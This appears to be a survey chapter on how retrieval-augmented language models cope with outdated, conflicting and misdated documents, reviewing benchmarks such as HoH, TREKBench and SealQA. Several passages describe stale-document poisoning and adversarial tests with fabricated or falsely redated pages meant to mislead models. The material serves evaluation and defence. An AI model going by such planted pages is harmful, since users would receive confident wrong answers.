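The formula also needs a sensible weight. At a = 0.75, time can make up for a difference in similarity of at most a third (0.25 / 0.75). A heavier weight on time would move more new pages up the ranking, but it would also push down good old pages about things that haven't changed. Liu and colleagues report that these settings had little effect on their results. Hassani and colleagues, who combined similarity with a different time score, found that the best weight for time was 0.6 on one question set, 0.8 on another and 0.3 on a third. There may therefore be no single good weight for an assistant that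 gets all kinds of questions.

The time score comes from a small network that estimates the period a passage is about. Unlike ordinary similarity, it isn't symmetric, so a passage about all of 2020 can match a question about one day that year better than a passage about that day matches a question about the whole year. On TimeQA, a set of questions about facts at particular times, adding this score to a standard retriever raised a 7B model's exact-match accuracy from 29.2% to 38.5%. But the competing passages came from a single article and differed mainly in the period they covered, so this was much easier than searching the web. On the question set where time had a weight of 0.8, all four retrievers returned fewer of the relevant passages in their top five results. *TempRetriever* (2025) instead builds the dates of the question and passage into their vectors.

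### Dates that mislead

The typing correction in the example is a common trick for making a page look fresh. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) note that search engines often reward pages that look fresh, though most page updates are minor edits that don't change the substance. They tested whether language models are also misled by apparent freshness when they rerank search results, which means reordering an initial list to improve it.

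Seven models, the newest from 2024, each ranked 100 passages per query. The researchers then added a false publication date to every passage. They dated the lowest-ranked passage 1 January 2025 and went back one year for each place up the ranking, so the top passage was dated 1926. When the models ranked the passages again, the average date in the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places.

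This evidence is weaker than it looks because the top ten started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling, even random, would have made them newer. The researchers don't report a second ranking without dates for comparison. The effect was also modest compared with a complete reversal of the list, which would have moved the average by 90 years.

Their other test is more convincing. Four open models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. The models switched in 9% to 25% of cases, and the larger model in each family switched less often. A preference for recent dates helps when the dates are accurate, but it also lets website owners easily promote old pages by putting new dates on them.

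Cheng and Dou tried ranking live web pages by date. When they favoured pages last modified shortly before the date in question, Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 50.2% to 31.1%. They suggest that the date of a page's last change is often not the date of the fact, and their software could not find a modification date for many pages. Adding the correct date to the search query also lowered the score, to 39.2%, so correcting the date can't always fix the badly dated queries in *BlindToChange*.

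### Working out the date from the text

A system can instead infer the relevant date from what the page contains. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, MRAG, needs no extra training and works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the question into its subject and its time limit, for example "Who won America's Next Top Model?" and "latest as of 2021".
2. The system searches for the subject alone. It breaks the best passages into sentences, and the language model also summarises each of the top five in one sentence.
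3. Each sentence gets one score for its subject and another for its date, and the system multiplies them. The passages with the highest-scoring sentences go to the model that answers.

The time score follows simple rules. For example, if the question asks for the latest event before 1981, a sentence with the date 1970 gets about 0.9. The system multiplies the scores, so a close subject match can't make up for an unsuitable date, as it could in a weighted sum.

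On the rewritten questions about well-known subjects, MRAG raised the share with the answer in the top passage from 54.7% to 61.3%. On the other half of TempRAGEval, which covers more obscure subjects, the share rose from 46.7% to 58.6%. With MRAG, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights correctly answered 65.8% of the questions about well-known subjects, up from 60.0%, and 49.2% of those about more obscure subjects, up from 44.0%. MRAG takes about twice as much computing as ordinary retrieval, and its summaries sometimes introduce errors. One error was that the Anaheim Ducks won ice hockey's Stanley Cup in 2009, when they had won only a playoff series.

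No question in TempRAGEval concerns anything after the models' training cutoffs, so these gains are weak evidence on whether retrieval can make up for what a model is too old to know. On the well-known subjects, Llama 3.1 70B scored 69.0% from memory when it reasoned step by step, and 69.2% with MRAG.

Chen and colleagues studied pages that express time vaguely. They had GPT-4o replace exact times in 1,000 Wikipedia passages with looser ones, such as "summer of 1914" for 28 July 1914, and measured how often the top five results included a passage from the right period. For MPNet, a widely used retriever, this rate fell from 79.1% to 67.1%. For BM25, which matches keywords, it fell from 55.7% to 45.9%. Some of the drop may come from poor rewriting. In one example, GPT-4o changed the date of an invasion from June 1941 to "around the mid-1940s", which is wrong as well as vague.

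Their remedy, DeFuzzRAG, uses a small language model to turn the question's time limit into a range of dates and then estimate a range for each retrieved passage. It discards passages whose range doesn't overlap with the question's, and fetches more if too few remain. With Llama 2 7B estimating the dates, the hit rate on the vague passages was 77.7%. That is 10.5 percentage points higher than MPNet's, which the researchers report as a relative improvement of 15.7%. BGE, another standard retriever, reached 74.3% with no special treatment of time, so switching from MPNet to BGE would have achieved most of the gain. DeFuzzRAG was also slower, taking 2.3 seconds per question compared with 0.7 for MPNet and 1.1 for BGE.

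The overlap rule is deliberately lenient. For a question about the Cold War before 1975, DeFuzzRAG kept a passage comparing the Cold War with the Napoleonic era because the passage's estimated range was 1799 to 1991. The same leniency could let through an outdated page about a current fact. If an old profile describes Hidalgo as mayor "since 2014" without giving an end date, a model could reasonably assume she is still mayor, and the page would pass a check for today's date.

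Passing more results to the model makes it less dependent on a perfect ranking. For the rewritten TempRAGEval questions about well-known subjects, the standard retriever ranked a passage containing the answer first for 54.7% of questions, in the top five for 82.6% and in the top 20 for 94.0%. But a longer list can also contain more outdated pages, and the model then has to choose among the results.

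## Choosing between conflicting versions of a fact

A retrieved page can contradict a model's memory, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls a context-memory conflict, or it can contradict another retrieved page, which the paper calls an inter-context conflict. Suppose a model remembers Hidalgo as mayor of Paris, and its search returns only the report of Grégoire's election. The model will answer correctly if it follows the page over its memory. If the search also returns the old profile of Hidalgo, preferring pages to memory no longer determines the answer, because the pages disagree. The weights can also hold two versions of a fact, as some models' did with Vietnam's provinces.

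These conflicts often occur together. When a fact has changed since the model's cutoff, an outdated page matches the model's memory, and only the current page contradicts both.

### When a page contradicts memory

In early experiments, models often ignored the passage they were given. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. Models trained on Natural Questions seldom gave the replacement answer more than half the time. A model trained on news questions gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Among the models trained on Natural Questions, larger ones relied more on memory.

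Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were just unconvincing, since a passage that names London as the US capital and then mentions the Washington Monument, for example, is incoherent. They instead had ChatGPT write coherent passages supporting wrong answers, and the models usually followed them. When two such passages contradicted GPT-4's memory, it kept its remembered answer only about 9% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also attributes the difference between the two studies to the quality of the evidence.

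The models went back to their remembered answers when at least one passage supported them. GPT-4 gave the remembered answer more than 60% of the time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it, and about half the time even when two of three passages contradicted it. This is a bad sign for recent facts, because a single old profile of Hidalgo could lead a model to answer from memory despite news of the election. However, the model wrote the supporting passages in this test itself, which may have made them unusually persuasive, and the models date from 2023.

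Readily following retrieved pages helps a model with new facts but misleads it when the page is outdated. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured this harm in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, using 317 outdated recommendations and rules from medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One was the advice to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly without documents and then incorrectly with one outdated document.

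An outdated document with a neutral heading that gave its year led a Qwen model to abandon 37% of its correct answers and a Llama model to abandon 30%. Adding the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation" raised those figures to 75% and 66%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, apparently with the same instruction. When the document was current, the models followed it in 97 to 100% of trials.

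The highest figures partly measure how well the models follow instructions, since they were told to do what the researchers then counted as a failure. The neutral figures are better evidence about ordinary use, but each comes from only about 50 questions. The documents were also very short, with little more than a year and a recommended approach, while a real page usually has more clues to its age. Still, developers often tell models to answer from the documents supplied, which is risky if some of them are old.

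Adding dates did little to solve the problem. In a separate test with 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, dating the question first to when the advice still applied and then to after it had lapsed. The models' answers changed only slightly. But when the researchers also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right answer for both dates in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

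The models' weak response to dates is partly reasonable. A rule from 2015 may still be in force in 2026, so someone who sees only those two years has to remember or guess whether it has changed. The larger models could compare a date with a stated time limit, but the document usually didn't include one. Few web pages do either because, for example, someone writing a profile of a serving mayor can't know when the mayor will leave office.

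In this study, remembering the newer answer sometimes kept a model from repeating an outdated one. Memory can't help with facts that changed after the training cutoff. For those, the model needs a current page and has to choose it over any outdated pages the search also returns.

### When pages contradict each other

In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) studied why real search results disagree. They took 458 questions from datasets that seemed likely to produce disagreements, including FreshQA. Expert annotators read an average of about nine results per question and sorted the questions into five types, each calling for a different kind of answer.

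| Type | Questions | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer plainly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Present the different views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the most recent answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source |

When models received the results without guidance, they answered in the appropriate way 59 to 68% of the time. Telling them the correct type of conflict raised this by an average of 24 percentage points. Most of that gain came from conflicts that didn't involve outdated pages. When told the type, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning improved from 36.2% to 87.9% on conflicting opinions, but only from 74.2% to 80.3% on outdated information and misinformation combined, a difference of about four questions.

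On questions with a single correct answer, the models' responses included it at least 87% of the time, but sometimes presented it badly. With outdated sources, a common fault was to hedge by presenting an old figure and a new one as rival claims. One response did this with two counts of visitors to the International Space Station, although the lower count was just older, and left the reader to choose between them.

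#### How much one old passage costs

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how much accuracy falls when an outdated passage accompanies the current one. They needed a large set of facts for which they had both versions, and they built it from monthly copies of Wikipedia, beginning with June and July 2024:

1. A program compares two copies of an article and picks out the sentences that changed.
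2. Simple rules discard edits that plainly don't alter a fact. A small language model then judges the remaining pairs, with deleted words struck through and new words underlined. The researchers trained it on 2,000 pairs that three annotators had checked, and it was 96.8% accurate.
3. A larger model writes a question with two answers, one current and one outdated. The new sentence becomes the current evidence and the old sentence the outdated evidence.
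4. A model reviews the questions and answers for quality.
5. Each month, the program looks for further changes. If an answer has changed again, it adds the new answer and keeps the old one with an "outdated" label.

This produced 96,124 questions, of which the researchers used 10,000 for testing. They gave each model the current passage along with others, the current date, and the date each document was last changed. They also told the models to prioritize the most recent information. The table compares two sets of three passages. Both contain the current passage, but in the second set an outdated passage replaces one that is merely on a similar subject. The remaining responses expressed uncertainty.

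| Passages supplied | Response | Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and two on similar subjects | Correct | 93.0 | 89.4 | 77.2 |
| Current and two on similar subjects | Wrong | 4.3 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Current, outdated and one on a similar subject | Correct | 81.1 | 66.9 | 54.5 |
| Current, outdated and one on a similar subject | Wrong | 14.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 |

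The outdated passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points and more than tripled the rate of wrong answers. The researchers' summary reports a loss of 20% or more, but that figure is for a combined score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Adding more passages on similar subjects did much less damage. With six of them and no outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B still answered 92.6% of questions correctly.

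The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect differed between models. When only the current and outdated passages were present, Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.1% with the newer one first and 75.1% with it last. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.1% with the newer one first and 70.0% with it last. FreshPrompt puts the newest evidence last, which would help Qwen2.5-7B but hurt Llama 3.1 70B.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which passage was current. When Llama 3.1 70B classified both passages correctly, it answered 93.2% of the questions correctly. When it classified the outdated passage correctly but not the current one, it answered only 52.4% correctly and gave a wrong answer 35.9% of the time.

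When the search returned only the outdated passage, the models often gave confident wrong answers. They were more cautious when it returned neither version. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) similarly found that models given documents about changing facts could do worse than models given no documents.

The test may be harder than the same task on the web. Its outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same article, so they were often nearly identical to the current ones. Old and new web pages usually differ in wording, source and subject matter, which gives a model more information for choosing between them. The results also cover only three models, all from 2024.

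### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

Hu and colleagues diagnose wrong answers with a procedure called TREKTrace, which includes the gold-evidence reruns described earlier. They applied it to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that did best on the 144 questions of TREKBench-Wild. The procedure works as follows:

1. People check the reference answer and the grading, and set aside cases in which either was wrong.
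2. TREKTrace compares the addresses of the gold pages with all the addresses that the search returned. If they don't match, GPT-5.4 extracts the key evidence from the gold pages and looks for the same facts in the retrieved pages.
3. If the evidence is missing, GPT-5.4 judges the queries. The failure belongs to the query if it asked for the wrong thing, and to the search tool if the query was reasonable.
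4. The model under test answers again using only the gold evidence. A wrong answer means that it can't interpret the evidence.
5. If that answer is right, the model tries again with the gold evidence and the other pages it originally retrieved. A wrong answer now means that those pages distracted it.

TREKTrace does the reruns even when the search missed the evidence, so it can trace a failure to both the search and the use of the evidence. Suppose an agent looked up the wrong year and never found the current page. If it would still have answered incorrectly given that page, TREKTrace records both faults. A method that stopped at the first fault would record only the failed search.

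Hu and colleagues found problems with the use of evidence in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and with the query or search in 27.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the more common problem with evidence, although failures to interpret it became more frequent on harder questions. Fixing the search alone could have corrected at most 11.1% of GPT-5.4's failures and none of Gemini's.

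Judging by the percentages and significance tests, the breakdown covers only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 missed 43 of the 144 questions, so more than half of its misses are missing from the breakdown. Some of these were probably due to faulty reference answers. Hu and colleagues report that in 76% of the cases with a faulty reference answer, the true answer had changed since the reference was written. A model can therefore be marked wrong for giving the current answer.

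Two reviewers checked TREKTrace's diagnoses of 94 failures and almost always agreed with them. Agreement was easier because they were reviewing the tool's output rather than diagnosing each failure from scratch. In the few disagreements, TREKTrace had attributed the failure to the search even though the retrieved pages contained the evidence. Correcting these cases would strengthen the finding that the use of evidence is the main bottleneck.

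#### Why other studies blame retrieval

Hu and colleagues note that earlier work found retrieval to be the main bottleneck. Some of that work recorded only the earliest fault, which makes blaming the search more likely. This can't fully explain the difference from Hu and colleagues' results, because counting the same way would have put the query or search at fault in only about a quarter of their cases.

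The quality of the search tool is probably more important. Both models in the breakdown used OpenAI's search. GPT-5.4 did far worse with Tavily, and search might well account for a much larger share of those failures. The questions matter too. In the revised version of *LiveSearchBench*, search was the main problem on single-fact questions about obscure subjects, whereas the questions in TREKBench-Wild usually have relevant pages and need more reasoning. The finding applies to strong models with a good search tool and is weak evidence about a system that seldom retrieves the current page.

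Hu and colleagues also disagree with earlier research, which found that reasoning models did as well with irrelevant documents as with the gold evidence alone. Irrelevant documents may be easy to ignore, but an old page that answers the same question, or a new page that answers a slightly different one, gives the model a plausible wrong answer.

### A test with more than old pages

To compare different kinds of distractor, Hu and colleagues built TREKBench-Ctrl. It uses the same 144 questions but supplies a fixed set of documents for each, so changes in search results can't affect the scores. Every set contains the gold evidence, usually with 15 to 20 distractors of up to four kinds:

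- Outdated pages are real pages from before the fact changed.
- Pages about a neighbouring question are also real, and often newer than the gold evidence. For a question about who has won Album of the Year most often, one such page names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists. It leaves out engineers, who can win it too.
- Republished pages are outdated pages to which the researchers gave a recent date.
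- Fabricated pages are copies of gold pages in which a language model changed the answer and as little else as possible.

The "mixed" condition combines the first two kinds. The adversarial conditions use all four kinds, with about half the distractors republished or fabricated. These altered pages have invented, suspicious-looking web addresses, such as one that includes the words "totally real news". The researchers showed the addresses in one version and hid them in the other. In the table, "filtered" means the model first chose which documents to keep and then answered from those.

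| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, filtered | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence only | 70.8 | – | 70.1 | – |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| With mixed real pages | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.8 | 58.3 |
| Adversarial, addresses shown | 43.1 | 57.6 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| Adversarial, addresses hidden | 34.0 | 43.1 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

Outdated pages lowered each model's score by only about 6 percentage points, even though there were often more than 15 of them. In *HoH*, Ouyang and colleagues' test, a single outdated passage lowered scores by at least 12 points. Newer models with reasoning may be better at rejecting old information, but the difference could also arise because the two tests use different questions and the old passages in *HoH* were unusually similar to the current ones.

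#### The shortcut of choosing the newest page

Hu and colleagues compared the dates of documents in *HoH* and in LongSeal, a related test by Pham and colleagues, and found that nearly all the distractors were older than the gold evidence. A model could therefore find the right document almost every time by picking the newest one, without working out whether it answered the question. This makes the losses in *HoH* more striking, because the models were given dates and told to prefer recent information, but still often chose the old answer.

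Choosing the newest page fails when that page answers a related but different question. Replacing half of the outdated pages with such pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by another 9 points, from 64.6% to 55.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain (the plausible range is 1.4 to 16.7 points), and Qwen3.8-27B lost only 2.1 points. Choosing the newest page also fails on the republished pages, where the oldest information can have the newest date.

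Hu and colleagues tested how much models depend on a document's date and web address by swapping these between documents while leaving the text unchanged. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when they swapped the dates of the gold evidence and the outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of the gold evidence and the adversarial pages. They conclude that models judge evidence more by surface signals than by content.

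It is sensible for a model to rely on those signals to some extent. If two pages differ only in the name of the mayor, the dates may be the only way to tell which is current, and a careful person would also choose wrongly if the dates had been swapped. The result shows that accurate dates and sources are useful to a model and that false ones can easily mislead it.

The number and position of the documents mattered much less. With 5, 10, 15 or 20 outdated pages, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 57.8% and 62.5% on the 64 questions from SealQA, and moving the gold evidence to the beginning, middle or end made little difference. Ouyang and colleagues had found that document order had a large effect in older models. With only 64 questions, though, Hu and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect.

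#### How realistic the falsehoods are

The adversarial scores are a poor guide to everyday searches. Cattan and colleagues found misinformation in the results for only 5 of their 458 questions, whereas about half the distractors in the adversarial conditions were false or had false dates. Several fabricated pages could also support the same wrong answer, making it look well corroborated. Xie and colleagues had found that models tend to choose the answer that more passages support.

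With the addresses hidden, it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right answer, because a fabricated page is almost the same as the gold page it came from and the text may not show which is genuine. Two people checked 30 questions and could find the correct answer each time, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that other questions may be ambiguous. The 34.0% score is best read as a measure of how well the model handles a deliberate attack. The 55.6% score with real pages is more relevant to ordinary use, although the researchers chose those pages because they were likely to mislead.

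### Filtering and reranking

Asking GPT-5.4-mini to choose documents before answering raised its accuracy against adversarial pages by 14.5 points when the pages' addresses were visible and by 9.1 points when the addresses were hidden. With real pages, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Qwen3.8-27B showed a similar pattern, apart from a negligible gain with outdated pages. Filtering can mistakenly discard the evidence for the correct answer, which the model then can't use. This risk is worth taking when many of the documents are false, but otherwise there may be little to gain.

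Hu and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that models can judge evidence better than they normally do, but the instructions may account for part of it. In the filtering prompt, they told the model to remove untrustworthy information. In the ordinary prompt, they told it to find the latest relevant value and did not mention reliability. Adding a warning about reliability to the ordinary prompt might have achieved some of the same gain without a separate step. They also report two conflicting sets of results for a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Its accuracy against adversarial pages with visible addresses was 34.8% without filtering and either 19.8% or 41.4% with it.

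In another test, the models listed each document's evidence and candidate answer before comparing them. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's score slightly with mixed real pages, from 55.6% to 56.9%, but lowered it from 43.1% to 35.4% against adversarial pages with visible addresses.

Reranking was no more successful. Hu and colleagues multiplied each document's relevance score by a weight for its age and kept the top ten:

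weight = 2^(−(d/365)²)

d is the number of days between the document's date and the end of the year the question refers to. A document dated one year before the end of that year gets half the weight of one dated at the end, and a document dated two years before gets a sixteenth. A republished page with a false date gets nearly full weight. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly lower with reranking than without it in all four conditions.

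Ahmed and colleagues had better results in a simpler setting, with one current and two outdated documents for each question. A reranker that used both relevance and date reduced by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned. The benefit was small when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could make the reranker rank an outdated document above the current one.

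Giving more weight to recent documents can also hide useful ones. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, penalizing older documents cut the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five results from 88.4% to 49.5%, but it also cut the share with a relevant current document from 87.1% to 70.2%.

*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined the same trade-off in 19 rerankers. Each had to find one current Wikipedia passage among 50 others, some from older versions of the article and some from current sections that didn't answer the question. Of the passages ranked above the right one, 84 to 98% were obsolete. That share depends partly on how many of the 50 were obsolete, so it doesn't prove that rerankers prefer old text. Still, the rerankers often ranked the current passage too low. On questions that explicitly asked for recent information, a reranker based on GPT-4o put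 it in the top five 99% of the time, but usually not first. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which had the highest overall ranking score on those questions, left it out of the top five 12% of the time.

The researchers then compared ways of improving that reranker. The table gives each method's ranking score, from 0 to 100, separately for facts that change and facts that don't. MRAG, described earlier, scores a sentence's subject and date separately, and TempRALM adds a time score to the relevance score.

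| Method | Changing facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified reranker | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| MRAG | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| Further training | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Best instruction for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |

TempRALM improved on changing facts but lost more than 20 points on unchanging ones. The other methods nearly matched or exceeded its improvement, with little or no loss on unchanging facts. A reranker can therefore be trained or instructed to prefer new pages more selectively than a simple time score does.

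A more direct solution is to store the period for which each fact is valid. *NuggetIndex* (2026) splits documents into individual facts and gives each a start and end date, so that the search can return only facts valid at the time the question refers to. The study also tested a simpler approach, keeping only the latest version of each document. On questions about facts at particular times, this almost eliminated contradictory answers but retrieved none of the information needed to answer correctly.

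Validity dates would supply the information that Ahmed and colleagues' larger models used so well, but somebody has to notice when a fact stops being true and record the date. In a company's own collection of rules or contracts, an editor can do this when a new version replaces an old one. On the open web, a system would have to find a later page, such as the report of Grégoire's election, recognise that it is about the same office, and infer the end date from it.

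## Multi-step search with reasoning

A search agent can look for that later page while answering a question. Suppose someone asks where the mayor of Paris was born. A system that searches only once, using the user's words, may get mostly pages about Hidalgo, who was mayor for 12 years. An agent can first search for the current mayor, read the report of Grégoire's election, and then search for Grégoire's birthplace.

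Searching in steps can also make an outdated answer look better supported. If the agent takes Hidalgo's name from memory, its first query will be about Hidalgo's birthplace. The search will return reliable pages that agree, and the agent will give a well-sourced answer about the wrong person. Extra searches make the answer more current only if one of them checks the assumption behind the others.

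### How the loop works

For *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang and colleagues built a simple version of the loop. At each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then takes one of three actions:

- It can search, which returns the title, address and a short extract for each of the top ten results.
- It can visit pages from those results, which returns their full text.
- It can stop and answer.

The software adds the results to the model's input, and the next turn begins. The researchers varied the maximum number of searches but always allowed five page visits.

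| Accuracy (%) by maximum number of searches | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 48.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.5 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.5 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

Most of the gain came from raising the limit from one search to three. Some open models ignored the one-search limit and failed the task for that reason, so part of the gain did not come from finding more information. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 answered 62.5% of the questions with a single search, which means that many of the questions written to require several articles needed only one search. Results were erratic beyond three searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 15 percentage points when the limit rose from five to seven, which the researchers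 don't explain.

### Search-o1, Search-R1 and SSRL

Search-o1 adds the loop to a reasoning model without changing its weights. A prompt tells the model that it can search by writing a query between special markers. When the closing marker appears, the software pauses the reasoning while it runs the query and inserts the results. Long web pages could derail the reasoning, so the model first condenses them into notes on the point it is working on. The method relies entirely on skills the model already has, which may be why, with the small models in *LiveSearchBench*, it did worse than a single search.

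Search-R1 trains the model to use the loop through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Nobody shows the model what a good query looks like. The reward depends only on the final answer:

r = 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise

Training updates the weights based on the reasoning and queries the model wrote, but not on the text the search returned, so the model learns to use pages rather than reproduce them.

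Self-search reinforcement learning (SSRL) trains a model without a search engine. The model writes a query, writes the "search results" itself from memory, and continues reasoning from them. It earns a reward for a correct final answer and for following the format. Training costs less because it needs no calls to a search service, and developers can connect a real search engine afterward because the format stays the same. For Llama3.2-3B, SSRL scored within half a point of Search-R1 on both the old and the new facts in *LIVESEARCHBENCH*. This suggests that the training mostly teaches a model how to write queries and reason from the results, which it can practise without real pages.

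### What the reward teaches about currency

A reward based on the final answer can teach a model to write valid search commands, split a question into parts and search again when the results don't contain the answer. These skills are useful for both old and new facts. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the supporting page is a week or ten years old, or on whether the model checked if the fact had changed.

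The training material matters as much as the reward. Search-R1 trains its model on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. That copy has only one version of each article and dates from about the same time as the questions, so the model got little practice at choosing between an old page and its replacement. Using the live web with the same questions could have been worse. If a reference answer from 2018 names Hidalgo as mayor of Paris, an agent that finds Grégoire gets no reward, and training pushes the model towards the outdated answer.

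The reward is also the same whether the model remembers an answer or finds it by searching. In an invented example, a model would get 60% of its training questions right with either method. Both would earn the same average reward, so training would not favour searching. On facts newer than the model's cutoff, however, searching might still succeed 60% of the time, while recall would almost always fail.

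SSRL is also limited because search results that a model writes from memory will rarely correct that memory. If the model's weights store Hidalgo as mayor, the page it writes will probably name Hidalgo too. The model can practise searching in several steps this way, but not discovering that a fact has changed.

Training on recent facts would solve part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues published more than 600 questions about news from May to September 2025 for this kind of reinforcement learning. A model whose training data ended before May 2025 could seldom earn the reward from memory. But the researchers told the question writer to avoid answers that might change, so the questions would reward a model for finding new facts but not for replacing old ones. They would also lose their value for later models that had already learned the news.

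### SealQA and the recency gap

Six researchers spent eight months on SealQA, and each question took more than an hour on average. Some of its questions have answers that change over time. One of these asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most search results feature their 2018 Turing Award, but the correct answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

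Each question was revised until several models failed it repeatedly. The hardest set, Seal-0, has 111 questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout all failed in 10 to 15 attempts, with and without search. Seal-Hard includes these and 143 other difficult questions that did not meet this standard, for a total of 254.

Pham and colleagues recorded when each answer last changed, and the table compares answers that last changed before 2024 with those that last changed in 2025. They tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini after publishing the questions and added the models' scores in an update. They don't report scores from memory for o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model before GPT-5.

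| Accuracy on Seal-Hard (%) | Memory, before 2024 | Memory, 2025 | With search, before 2024 | With search, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 7.1 |
| o3 | – | – | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 26.7 | 4.3 | 58.9 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 67.1 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.6 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 5.4 |

With search, o3 had a recency gap of 31.4 points. GPT-5, released a few months later, had a gap of 34.1 points without search and 9.1 with it. Search eliminated GPT-5 mini's gap. Judging by the percentages, the 2025 group had only 69 questions for these three models, so GPT-5's remaining gap could be due to chance. On all 254 questions, search raised GPT-5's score from 37.8% to 63.8% and GPT-5 mini's from 16.9% to 60.2%.

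With search, o3 scored 39.2% on questions whose answers never change and 17.2% on those whose answers typically change within a year. GPT-5 scored 64.6% and 53.1%, respectively. GPT-5 mini did slightly better on the fast-changing questions (60.9%) than on the fixed ones (55.7%).

This is unusually good evidence that retrieval can make a model as accurate on new facts as on old ones, but Pham and colleagues could not stop GPT-5 from reaching the published questions and answers through its search tool. Finding the answers there would have worked equally well for old and new facts, which would shrink the gap. GPT-5 still missed more than a third of the questions, so it can't have done this routinely.

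The other weakness is that the questions were chosen because models failed them. Models could fail a question about 2025 just because they had not learned the fact, while a question about an older fact usually had to be difficult in some other way. The old questions are therefore probably trickier than the new ones, which would make the recency gap smaller than it would be on ordinary questions. This suggests that o3's large gap is, if anything, an underestimate.

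The selection also makes the scores a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, and it exaggerates the progress of later models. Seal-0 includes only questions on which GPT-4.1 scored zero, so a later model could not score lower. GPT-5 scored 43.2% on that set, and its overall score implies that it answered about 80% of the other 143 questions correctly.

#### Why DeepSeek-R1 got worse

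The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, fell from 22.4% to 11.0% on Seal-Hard when it was given search results. Pham and colleagues used FreshPrompt, which put a single set of Google results into the model's input. R1 did not control the search, so this drop isn't evidence against multi-step search. The model's recency gap shrank from 35.6 to 9.4 points, mostly because it answered fewer questions about old facts correctly. A later version of R1 fell less, from 19.3% to 15.4%.

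FreshPrompt also did little for GPT-4.1, which scored 15.0% from memory, 14.6% with FreshPrompt and 20.5% with ChatGPT's own search. Another method, Self-Ask, splits a question into smaller ones and searches for those. It generally did better than FreshPrompt but still lowered R1's score.

Finding the right page would have solved only part of the problem for these models. When given only a page that supported the correct answer, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% and the later version of R1 scored 49.2%. GPT-5 scored higher than both when it had to find pages with its own search.

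#### People and longer reasoning

Five researchers who had not written the questions tried a sample of 50 from Seal-Hard, with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best of them scored 64.0%. On the same sample, o3 scored 28.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 6.0%. When the researchers then received five pages per question, one correct and four conflicting or misleading, their average rose to 50.4%. Even people who had the right page were wrong about half the time, so failing these questions does not show that a model is unusually weak. The comparison does not include GPT-5.

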